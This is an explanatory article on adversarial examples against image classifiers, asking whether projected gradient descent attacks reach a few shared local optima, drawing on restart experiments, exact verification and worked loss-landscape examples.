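# Do adversarial examples share internal features and fall into a few local minima of the loss?

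## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and output a probability for each label on a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe the effect in deep networks, according to the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018).

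The best-known adversarial example is a altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the changed picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the added pattern by itself "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint picture of a gibbon, or at least not one that the network recognised out of context.

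Attackers search for such changes, usually guided by the network's own gradients. According to one claim, the search keeps reaching the same few local minima of the loss, and the inputs it finds there share features inside the network. The idea has some appeal because networks with different designs and training data often make mistakes on the same altered picture. The claim combines several statements, and some of them can be true while others are false. Separating them requires a few definitions.

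### The search for an adversarial example

The loss measures how badly a network's output fits a label. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. For the panda picture, the loss on "panda" was 0.55 before the change. Afterwards, the network assigned 99.3% probability to "gibbon", which left at most 0.7% for "panda" and so a loss of at least 4.96. The loss is usually written L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the input and y is the label.

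Training changes θ to lower the loss over many examples, while an attack keeps θ fixed and changes x. The "local minima" in the claim are therefore points in the space of possible pictures, not settings of θ like the minima discussed in training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all these rates efficiently.

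The perturbation, δ, is the change that the attacker adds to the input. It has to stay small, and a norm measures its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget ε is the largest size allowed. Under the L∞ norm, the allowed perturbations form a box, because each pixel can change independently by up to ε. Mądry and colleagues also mention other limits, which allow small rotations or images that produce similar activations in a hidden layer of VGG, another image classifier. The last of these partly determines in advance whether adversarial examples share internal features, because it keeps the altered image's activations in a network close to the original's.

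Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit to explain why changing each input by only 0.007 can be enough to fool a network. The unit computes w·x, the sum of the inputs times their weights, so a perturbation δ changes its output by w·δ. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Take n = 150,000, roughly the number of colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and m = 0.01. With ε = 0.007, the output changes by 10.5. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical change would be about 0.03. This is why random noise of the same size seldom fools a network, and why the direction of a perturbation matters so much.

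The standard method of search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, and researchers were still using it in 2025. It repeats one update:

δₜ₊₁ = Π[ δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)) ]

Here δₜ is the perturbation after t steps, and the gradient gives the slopes at the altered input x + δₜ. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's slope, giving +1 where a higher value raises the loss, −1 where a lower value does, and 0 where the slope is zero. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget. For a box, it changes any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.

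*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, implements PGD in a few lines of code, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.01 and 20 steps, which are just enough to move a pixel across the full width of the box. On a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate from 1.1% to 70.8%. A run can begin at δ = 0 or at a random point in the box. A restart is a new run on the same input from another random point. The panda picture came from the older fast gradient sign method, which is PGD with a single step from δ = 0 and α = ε.

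### Maxima, minima and one word for both

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. The update has a plus sign because the attacker is looking for a maximum of the loss on the true label. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with a chosen wrong label and changes the plus to a minus, so that the search moves towards a minimum of the loss on that label. The computer scientist Anish Athalye describes the goal of a targeted attack as maximizing the log-probability of the chosen label inside an L∞ box. This is the same as minimizing the loss, since cross-entropy is minus the log-probability.

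The phrase "local minima of the loss" fits targeted attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues, who studied untargeted ones, write about local maxima. "Local optimum" covers both, and means a point within the budget from which no small allowed step helps the attacker. The gradient at such a point need not be zero, because the point can lie on the boundary of the box, where the loss still slopes in the attacker's favour but a step in that direction would exceed the budget.

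### What it would mean to share features

A network computes its answer in layers. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer, and the single numbers are activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as striped fur or a curved edge, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) has the formula

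h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b

in which h is the representation, each fᵢ is the direction of one feature, aᵢ is the strength of that feature in the present input, and b is a constant vector. On this model two adversarial examples share features if the attack has changed the same aᵢ in both. Nobody observes the aᵢ directly, and the number of features k may exceed the number of dimensions of h (researchers call this superposition), in which case different mixtures of features can add up to the same vector. Similar activations are therefore evidence of shared features, and not quite the same thing.

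### Four questions and their measurements

The claim comes apart into four questions:

- Do restarts on one input end at the same point?
- Do they end at the same loss value?
- Do different inputs share perturbation directions?
- Do adversarial inputs have similar representations?

To test whether restarts reach the same perturbation, we can measure the distance and angle between their endpoints. If two runs on the same image end at δ and δ′, the Euclidean distance between them is ‖δ − δ′‖, and their cosine similarity is δ·δ′ / (‖δ‖‖δ′‖), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also uses cosine similarity to compare PGD perturbations with those that are optimal according to a theory. Cosine similarities should be compared with the level expected by chance. Two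 random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.04 of zero. Unrelated endpoints would therefore be nearly perpendicular, and even a similarity of 0.2 would be far above chance.

Loss values are simpler to compare because each run ends with one number, so the experimenter only has to check how much these numbers vary over many restarts. The loss at random points in the box is a useful baseline. If the final losses vary little, one run is about as good for the attacker as another, wherever the runs ended. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were similar even though the endpoints were far apart.

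For directions that different inputs have in common, one can compute the gradient gᵢ at each of N inputs and form the matrix

C = (1/N) · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

This is the covariance matrix of the gradients, taken about zero rather than about their mean, so that a direction common to all of them still counts. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared length of the gradients along its eigenvector. If a few eigenvalues make up most of the total, the gradients of different pictures lie mostly in a few common directions. There might then be a universal perturbation, a single δ that causes errors on many different inputs. If the eigenvalues are all about equal, the gradients have no such common set of directions. However, the test only measures the gradient at each picture, and an attack of many steps can end up in a different direction from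 the gradient it started with.

To test whether the representations are similar, an experimenter records the activations at some layer for many adversarial inputs and compares them, again by distance or cosine similarity. The experimenter can compare positions, h(x + δ), or shifts, h(x + δ) − h(x). These can give different results, because adding the same shift to the activations for a dog and a lorry leaves them as far apart as before. Distance in pixels can't replace either measure, since, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, pictures that look identical to a person can belong to entirely different classes in the network's representation. If every attack has "gibbon" as its target, the activations near the output will have some similarity, because the last layer gives "gibbon" only for certain activations. Ordinary pictures that the network labels "gibbon" share that similarity, so they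 are the baseline, and the claim is interesting only if adversarial inputs have more in common than they do.

### Two small models in which the answers differ

The claim holds about as well as it can in a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which converts a score w·x + b into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25. The gradient of such a model is a multiple of w at every input, so the worst perturbation is ε·sign(w) for one digit and its negative for the other. If no weight is zero, all restarts on an image that run long enough reach the same corner of the box, and therefore the same loss. The matrix C has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the score of every image moves by the same amount, ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

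A single bend in the loss is enough to make PGD restarts stop at different points. Suppose a network with four input pixels computes only h = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and the loss on the true label rises with h until h = 2 and stays level from there on. The input is x = 0, and each pixel may change by up to 1. PGD starts at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) with a step size of 0.1. The loss has the same positive slope in all four pixels, so every step adds 0.1 to each of them, and after five steps the run reaches (1, 1, 0, 0). There h = 2, the slope is zero, and the search stops. A restart from (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) stops at (0, 0, 1, 1) for the same reason.

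The two perturbations have no pixel in common, so their dot product is 0 and they are orthogonal. The distance between them is 2, somewhat more than the usual distance between two random points of this box (about 1.6). The loss is the same at both, and so is h, the only thing the network computes from the pixels, even though they would count as unrelated optima if judged by distance and angle. Comparing gradients gives a different result again. At every input with h below 2, the gradient points along (1, 1, 1, 1), so different inputs share one direction completely, while each of the two perturbations lies at 45° to it.

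Even the number of optima depends on whether one counts points or connected regions. Any allowed perturbation with h of 2 or more is a local optimum here, so there are infinitely many such points, but they all lie in one connected region. The path (1 − s, 1 − s, s, s), for example, leads from the first endpoint to the second as s goes from 0 to 1, and h stays at 2 the whole way.

The choice of layer also matters. Suppose the network first computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₃ + x₄, and then h = u + v. The output is unchanged, but the two adversarial inputs now have orthogonal activations at the first layer, (2, 0) and (0, 2), and identical activations at the second. An experimenter who recorded only u and v would report that the attacks have nothing in common, which is false at the second layer, where the output is determined.

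## How many different optima an attack finds around one input

Mądry and colleagues wanted to train networks on the worst perturbation of each image, so they needed to know whether PGD comes close to finding it. A deep network's loss can have many separate maxima as a function of the pixels, and a search that only climbs may stop at a low one. Earlier researchers had considered the problem intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. To check how well PGD does, Mądry and colleagues ran it from many starting points and compared where the runs ended.

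### The restart experiment of 2017

They used five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they drew 100,000 random starting points from the L∞ box and ran the attack from each one until the loss stopped rising. They did this for normally trained networks and for adversarially trained ones, which are trained on PGD examples instead of the original images.

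The loss rose at a similar pace from different starting points and levelled off after a few steps. For each image, the final losses of the 100,000 runs formed a narrow peak, without outliers. Adversarial training moved the peak to a much lower loss but left it narrow. These results are evidence that the optima have similar values.

The distances between pairs of endpoints, however, were close to what one would expect for two random points in the box, and the angles were close to 90°. If an image had only ten optima, all equally easy to reach, a tenth of all pairs of runs would end at the same point, at distance zero. If a single optimum attracted half of the runs, a quarter of the pairs would coincide. The measured distances are inconsistent with so many coincidences, so PGD must be reaching many different points, although the experiment doesn't show how many.

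Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two endpoints. It was highest at the ends and a constant factor lower in the middle, so the endpoints were separate peaks, at least along that line. But even in the middle, the loss was considerably higher than at a random point in the box. The network may respond to two orthogonal perturbations in much the same way, as it did in the four-pixel example above.

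Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they would have lowered the loss if that gradient had stayed constant. The correlation with that gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew, which Mądry and colleagues took as a sign that a few directions don't capture the full variety of attacks.

This evidence comes from only ten images in two small datasets, but it fairly directly contradicts the claim of "a few local minima" if a minimum means a point in pixel space. The claim holds only in that the minima have similar loss values.

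### The conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the narrow peaks that no first-order attack (one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input) would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. They did not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, but thought that gradient methods would have difficulty finding them.

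The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of starting points from which the search reaches it. If the basins of all the much better maxima together fill a fraction p of the box, then N random restarts miss them all with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 100,000, this falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 100,000, so for the images in the experiment, the basins of any much better maxima probably filled less of the box than that.

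A small difference in loss can still decide whether the attack succeeds. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 91.8% under 100-step PGD with one start and 89.3% with 20 starts. So for about one image in forty, a single run failed but at least one of twenty succeeded. This is compatible with a narrow peak of final losses, because if the loss at which the label changes lies inside the peak, some runs end just above it and others just below.

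### What exact verification finds that PGD misses

Restarts can't reveal an optimum that no run reaches. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replaced the search with an exact calculation. Their networks consist of linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute y = max(x, 0). Suppose that, for all the allowed perturbations, the input x of one unit stays between a negative number l and a positive number u. They give the unit an extra variable a, which may only be 0 or 1, and require

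y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, these conditions force y to be 0, and if a = 1, they force y to equal x. Checking whether any point in the box gets a wrong label then becomes a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Most ReLUs never switch within the box and need no extra variable, which greatly reduces the number of possible combinations. In one network of 4,804 units, only about 121 could switch on average.

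Tjeng and colleagues settled the question for every MNIST test image on several networks. The table gives their results for four networks of the same design, each trained to withstand perturbations of the size in its row. The last column is calculated from the others and covers only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and that have an adversarial example.

| Budget ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images missed by PGD |
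|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD missed more than two in five of the vulnerable images at the largest budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, so its chance of success from one random start is the fraction of the box that these basins fill. To estimate this chance, they grouped the images by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and ran PGD once on each image. PGD nearly always succeeded when this size was well below the budget. The success rate fell sharply as the size approached the budget, presumably because only a small part of the box then contained adversarial examples. They warn that one could exploit this by training a network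 so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

Basin size also depends on the network. For images with the same smallest perturbation, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for a larger budget. However, with one run per image, the success rate is an average over many images and does not show how many basins surround any one of them.

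These results limit what one can infer from a narrow peak of final losses, because PGD can end at similar values run after run while the box still contains a point that changes the label. They don't refute the conjecture, which concerns attacks that use gradients, since the solver searches differently. More restarts would probably also have recovered some of the missed examples.

### Attacks that search more widely

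Conjugate-gradient attacks are a more direct test of the conjecture, since they too use only gradients. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, replaced the gradient in the PGD update with

s⁽ᵏ⁾ = ∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) + β⁽ᵏ⁾ s⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

where f is the attacker's objective, s⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ is the previous search direction, and the attack calculates β⁽ᵏ⁾ from the change in the gradient between steps. They compared this attack, ACG, with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size. Both attacks had five starts of 100 steps each on 64 robust models.

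ACG fooled more images than Auto-PGD on 63 of the 64 models. On 62 of them, the gain was between 0.14 and 1.18 percentage points, which is hardly "significantly better" in the conjecture's sense. On the remaining model, a CIFAR-10 network, the success rate rose from 49.67% to 55.77%. Using five starts instead of one raised Auto-PGD's success rate there by less than a point, while ACG reached 53.40% from a single start. On about three quarters of the models, one start of ACG did at least as well as five of Auto-PGD.

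The attacks also differed in which wrong class they targeted. Their objective was the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, so the target at any moment is the wrong class with the highest score. On CIFAR-10, ACG changed its target at least once on 42.47% of the images, and Auto-PGD on only 1.36%. Where ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, the two had ended with different targets in 96.14% of cases. Where both succeeded, the targets differed in only 6.18%. So even two rather different searches mostly push an image towards the same wrong class. Sharing a target is much weaker agreement than reaching the same optimum, but it might explain some of the impression that attacks keep finding the same thing.

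Results on the model with the large gap also give some evidence of when a run settles on a basin. Both attacks begin with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box, and halve it when progress slows. When Yamamura and colleagues used conjugate gradients only at that first step size and ordinary gradients afterwards, the success rate was 55.77%, the same as for ACG throughout. With the order reversed, it was 50.85%. The large early steps evidently matter most, and 100,000 starts of a search that takes small steps from the beginning might still leave parts of the box unexplored.

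*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents an attack that solves a series of convex problems instead of climbing the loss. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions on which it is linear. Within one region, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is a convex problem, so any local optimum is the best solution in that region. There are far too many regions to check them all, so the attack samples points near the best perturbation found so far and solves the problem in 400 or 500 of the surrounding regions. In most cases it did at least as well as the best of PGD and two other established attacks. For some networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations, and for some with provable guarantees, the established attacks had overestimated robustness to L2 perturbations, sometimes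 by a large margin. The similarity of PGD's results is therefore not reliable evidence that they are close to the best possible.

More recent experiments with restarts are smaller or use a different search space. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) ran PGD from three random points per input on vision transformers and on CLIP models, which relate images to text. Restarts raised the success rate on all four datasets, so the starting point still matters on newer architectures. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) compared an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines a population of candidates, with a local search that restarted whenever it got stuck. With the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary algorithm found 8% to 61% more attacks on MNIST, depending on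 the digit, and 22% to 36% more on CIFAR-10. Both methods searched a latent space, a compressed description of whole images, so the optima they found may not correspond to any found under a limit on pixel changes.

### The thousand-seed study of 2026

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, took up the question of multiple optima directly. They wanted to use adversarial attacks as a benchmark for global optimisation methods, which is only worthwhile if the problem has many local optima. Their objective was

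−log p(x + δ) − α‖δ‖²

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true label, and α sets the penalty for large perturbations. The attack tries to make this as high as possible. They tested a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a standard classifier, on ImageNet.

Their local search uses the network's probabilities but no gradients. It starts at δ = 0, picks one colour value of one pixel at random, and raises it by a small step. It keeps the change if the objective has not fallen, and repeats this until the network makes a mistake. In a second phase, it lowers each raised value in turn as far as it can while the mistake persists. The text gives 1,000 random seeds per image, but some figure captions give 100.

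Different seeds produced different perturbations. For two CIFAR-10 images, maps of the average change and its standard deviation showed some areas that practically no run had altered and others that only some runs had. The final objective also varied from seed to seed on many images. Zarzecki and Arabas present this spread as one box plot per image, without summary figures, so readers can't compare it with the narrow peaks from 2017. They conclude that the problem has many local optima, reasoning that with only one, every seed would have reached the same perturbation.

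That inference is doubtful, because the search stops growing the perturbation at the classifier's first mistake instead of continuing to a maximum of the loss. Consider a linear classifier for images with 3,072 colour values, as in CIFAR-10, where all the weights are equal and the label changes once the increases add up to 1. With steps of 0.1, the search stops after ten steps, and the second phase can't lower any of the raised values without restoring the correct label. Different seeds will raise different sets of values, and there are about 10²⁸ ways to choose ten out of 3,072. Yet the loss has a single best corner, as it did for the classifier of 3s and 7s. With unequal weights, the size of the perturbation and the final objective would also vary between seeds.

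The study shows that changing any of many different sets of pixels can cause a network to make mistakes, which agrees with the distances that Mądry and colleagues measured. But it is weak evidence of how many local optima there are, regardless of the number of seeds.

### When two endpoints count as different

PGD runs can also stop too early. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD needed a median of only three steps of size ε/4 to fool an undefended ImageNet network. If two runs start at random points and both move each pixel in the same direction, after three such steps they are still about 70% as far apart as when they started. An experimenter who saved the first successful perturbation from each run would count two optima where there may be only one. For other images PGD needed thousands of steps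 to succeed, so a small fixed number of steps isn't safe either.

Running PGD for more steps doesn't always make it converge. When no adversarial example was within reach, Doldo and colleagues often saw PGD jump back and forth between points on the boundary of the box. The step size is fixed, so the search can overshoot the best boundary point, turn back and overshoot it again. The final point then depends on whether the number of steps was odd or even.

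The size of such a jump helps in choosing a distance threshold, below which two endpoints count as the same. In a CIFAR-10 example from Doldo and colleagues, PGD alternated between two points, and the signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so about 15% of the 3,072 signs changed at each step. If the step size were ε/4, the two points would be about 5.4ε apart, whereas two random points in the box are about 45ε apart. A threshold below 5.4ε would count this one cycle as two optima, and a threshold near 45ε would merge unrelated endpoints. Between these values the choice is a judgement, and a count means little unless it stays about the same over a range of thresholds.

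To compute their Diversity Index, Yamamura and colleagues take the last ten points of a search, connect those within a distance θ of each other, and measure how far the connected points are from forming tight clusters. They average the result over all values of θ up to the diameter of the box, so the index doesn't depend on a single threshold. They used it to follow individual runs and found ACG's more diverse than Auto-PGD's, but the same calculation could compare the endpoints of restarts.

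Another difficulty is that PGD leaves a pixel at its random starting value if the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero, so two runs can differ there only because they started at different values. Something like this may have contributed to the distances measured in 2017. Two orthogonal perturbations that change every pixel by the full ε are about 1.7 times as far apart as two random points in the box. If the endpoints were only as far apart as random points, many of their pixels can't have reached the limit, and some may hardly have moved. An experimenter could check this by resetting the pixels that hardly moved to their values in the unperturbed input and measuring whether the loss changes.

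Even converged endpoints that differ in pixels that matter may belong to one connected region. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, ran PGD twice on the same image from different random points and joined the two endpoints, δ₁ and δ₂, with a curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)² δ₁ + 2(1 − t)t δ_c + t² δ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from δ₁ to δ₂, and the control point δ_c determines how it bends. They started with δ_c halfway between the endpoints and moved it to raise the average loss along the curve, projecting every point back into the budget. They did this for 25 images from CIFAR-10 and 25 from ImageNet. Under the L∞ and L2 norms, the network misclassified the image at every intermediate point they tested.

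Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples lie on connected manifolds rather than at isolated points. For the pairs they tested, the two endpoints seem to belong to a single region of misclassified inputs. The dip in loss that Mądry and colleagues found along straight segments doesn't contradict this, because a curve can go around the points where the loss is low. But the loss can fall a long way along such a curve while the network still misclassifies every point, so the endpoints could still be separate local maxima of the loss within that region.

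## How gradients determine where an attack ends

The only information PGD uses about the network is the gradient at the points it visits. Its restarts end at different perturbations with similar losses. How would the gradient have to vary within the budget to produce that result?

### A constant gradient gives one best perturbation

Suppose the loss on the true label is exactly linear within the budget:

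L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient at the original input x, and at least one of its components is not zero. L(x) is fixed, so an untargeted attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible.

Under the L2 norm, g·δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between g and δ. The length ‖δ‖ can't exceed ε and the cosine can't exceed 1, so g·δ is at most ε‖g‖. It reaches this maximum only if δ has length ε and points in the same direction as g, which gives δ = εg/‖g‖.

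Under the L∞ norm, the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε, so g·δ is largest when each term gᵢδᵢ is largest. If gᵢ is not zero, its term reaches the maximum, ε|gᵢ|, only at δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). If no gᵢ is zero, the only best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(g). If a pixel has gᵢ = 0, its δᵢ can take any allowed value without changing g·δ, and the best perturbations fill a whole face or edge of the box of allowed perturbations.

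*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives both solutions from one inequality, along with a third for a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. Under that limit, the attacker puts the entire allowed change into the pixel where the loss has the steepest slope.

The choice of norm strongly affects how far an attack moves pixels that have little effect on the loss. For a gradient g = (3, 0.1) and ε = 1, the best L2 perturbation is about (0.999, 0.033). The best L∞ perturbation is (1, 1), which moves the second pixel as far as the first even though its slope is thirty times smaller.

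When the loss is linear, an attack can't get stuck at a local maximum below the highest loss the budget allows. This is because the straight path from any allowed perturbation to the best one stays within the budget, and the loss never falls along it. The loss can therefore have separate local maxima only if its gradient changes within the budget. A changing gradient doesn't guarantee separate maxima, since the gradient also changes around a single rounded peak.

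### Two gradients, two optima

The smallest example has two pixels and an L2 budget of 1, so the allowed perturbations form a disc. The loss is

L(δ) = max(a·δ, b·δ), with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.9).

A network with a single ReLU can compute this function, because max(u, v) = v + max(u − v, 0). Where δ₁ is greater than 0.9δ₂, the loss is δ₁ and its gradient is a. Elsewhere, the loss is 0.9δ₂ and its gradient is b. Each piece is linear and reaches its highest loss in the direction of its own gradient, so there are two local optima 90° apart, (1, 0) with a loss of 1.0 and (0, 1) with a loss of 0.9. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, (0.5, 0.5), the loss is only 0.5. Along the edge of the disc, the loss falls less, but it still drops to 0.67.

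The starting point determines which optimum a run reaches. A step along a raises δ₁ and leaves δ₂ alone, and the projection back onto the disc shrinks both by the same factor, so a run that starts on a's side of the line stays there. The same is true for b. Since the line passes through the centre of the disc, half of all random starts lead to the weaker optimum, however many steps the attack takes.

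Even a linear classifier can have several separate optima if the attacker maximizes the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, as Yamamura and colleagues did. Each wrong class contributes one linear piece to this objective, so a ten-class classifier has at most nine optima. That is far too few to account for the endpoints that Mądry and colleagues found with 100,000 restarts. In deep networks, the additional optima presumably arise because the slope of each score also changes within the perturbation budget.

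The example extends to any number K of orthogonal gradients g₁, …, g_K with similar lengths. Let the loss be the largest of the products gₖ·δ, with an L2 budget of ε. Near the point εgₖ/‖gₖ‖, the other products are close to zero, so gₖ alone determines the loss, and the point is a local optimum with loss ε‖gₖ‖. The K optima have similar losses, and any two of them are 90° apart. If the gradients have equal lengths, the loss midway between two optima is half the loss at either. With 784 such gradients in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, two random starts would lead to the same optimum one time in 784, and the loss at a random point would be about 0.11 of the maximum. This is roughly the pattern in the 2017 restart experiment.

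### A different loss with much the same pattern

The resemblance doesn't prove that real networks have many unrelated gradients. Consider another loss on 784 pixels, this time with an L∞ budget:

L(δ) = (δ₁ + … + δ₇₈) + 0.02 · (|δ₇₉| + … + |δ₇₈₄|)

PGD raises each of the first 78 pixels to ε. It moves each of the other 706 to ε if it started above zero and to −ε if it started below, because the loss rises slightly in both directions from zero. There are 2⁷⁰⁶ local optima, and the loss is about 92ε at each. Two restarts agree on the first 78 pixels and, by chance, on about half of the rest, so their cosine similarity is about 0.10, an angle of 84°. The loss is about 85ε at the midpoint of a typical pair and about 7ε at a typical random point.

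Final losses and angles are almost the same as with K orthogonal gradients, but here all the runs agree on 78 pixels that account for 85% of the loss. The pixels on which they differ have little effect on it. Under the L2 norm, pixels with small slopes change only slightly, so the endpoints for the same loss would be about 5° apart.

At the midpoint, the loss falls by 50% with K equal gradients but by only about 8% in the second example. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips by a constant factor, which is consistent with either case. An experimenter could also compare the endpoints on only the pixels where the slope is steep and see whether the angle between the endpoints shrinks.

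### When theory guarantees a single optimum

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved some results about PGD for a simple kind of network. It has one hidden layer of m units:

f(x + δ) = Σᵣ aᵣ · log(1 + exp(wᵣ·(x + δ)))

The function log(1 + eᶻ), called softplus, is a ReLU with a rounded corner. The loss is (y − f)², where y is the correct output, and the budget limits the L2 norm of the perturbation. The weights are random, as they are before training. Each component of wᵣ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, and each aᵣ is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. Deng and colleagues also assume that the output stays some distance from y everywhere within the budget.

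Their main theorem is that PGD from a random start very probably ends close to a local optimum on the boundary of the budget, if the network is wide enough and both the budget and the step size η are small enough. The number of steps needed grows at most as 1/η². The required width grows as d^(5/2), which for MNIST is about 17 million hidden units times an unknown constant. The largest permitted budget shrinks as 1/(log m)².

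In the proof, an attack run starts inside the ball of allowed perturbations δ. The gradient there is never close to zero, so every step makes progress and the run soon reaches the boundary. It can settle on the boundary only where the gradient is parallel to δ, because anywhere else it could raise the loss by moving along the boundary. A small ball has a sharply curved boundary, and this curvature outweighs that of the network's output, so every resting point is a peak or a trough of the loss on the boundary, not a saddle point (a peak in some directions and a trough in others). If all the gradients in the ball point within about 45° of each other, a run from a random start never comes near a trough.

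A second theorem states that, when ε is below some threshold, the boundary of the ε-ball very probably has only one local optimum. As the ball shrinks, the gradients at any two points in it become nearly parallel. An optimum has to lie in the direction of its own gradient, so all the optima must lie in a narrow cone, where the curvature of the boundary allows only one.

The same principle works for any smooth loss, even without random weights. Suppose the gradient's length is at least G everywhere in the ball, and the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. Any optimum δ equals ε times the unit vector along the gradient there. If δ and δ′ are both optima, the distance between them is ε times the distance between their unit vectors, which is at most (εβ/G)·‖δ − δ′‖. When ε < G/β, this bound is less than ‖δ − δ′‖ unless the two points coincide,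 so there can be only one optimum.

Losses with sharp bends can also have a threshold. If the loss in the two-gradient example is instead L(δ) = max(δ₁, 0.9δ₂ − 0.45), the bend no longer passes through the original input. An attack can then reach the region where the second gradient applies once ε exceeds 0.33, but that region has its own optimum only once ε exceeds 0.5.

Deng and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation budget brings the optima closer together, and that this partly explains why the final losses measured in 2017 were similar. But a small budget would also bring the attacks' endpoints closer together, and the 2017 endpoints lay in nearly perpendicular directions. So the second theorem evidently doesn't apply to the 2017 networks, or at least the similarity of their losses needs another explanation.

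### Input scale and adversarial training

Attackers usually choose ε in proportion to the size of the inputs, so ε = r·(average ‖x‖) for some ratio r. If all pixel values are divided by ten and r stays fixed, ε also becomes ten times smaller. The random weights stay the same, so the gradients vary less within the budget. In simulations with two inputs and 16 hidden units, Deng and colleagues found a single optimum at an input scale of 0.01, even with r = 10, which allows a perturbation ten times as large as the input. With larger inputs, they found many optima unless r was small. Wider networks generally had fewer irregularities.

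This result is more about untrained networks than about images. Dividing the inputs and the budget by ten and multiplying the first layer's weights by ten leaves every product wᵣ·(x + δ) unchanged, so the optima are the same except that they are ten times smaller. Training could therefore undo much of the benefit of smaller inputs by increasing these weights.

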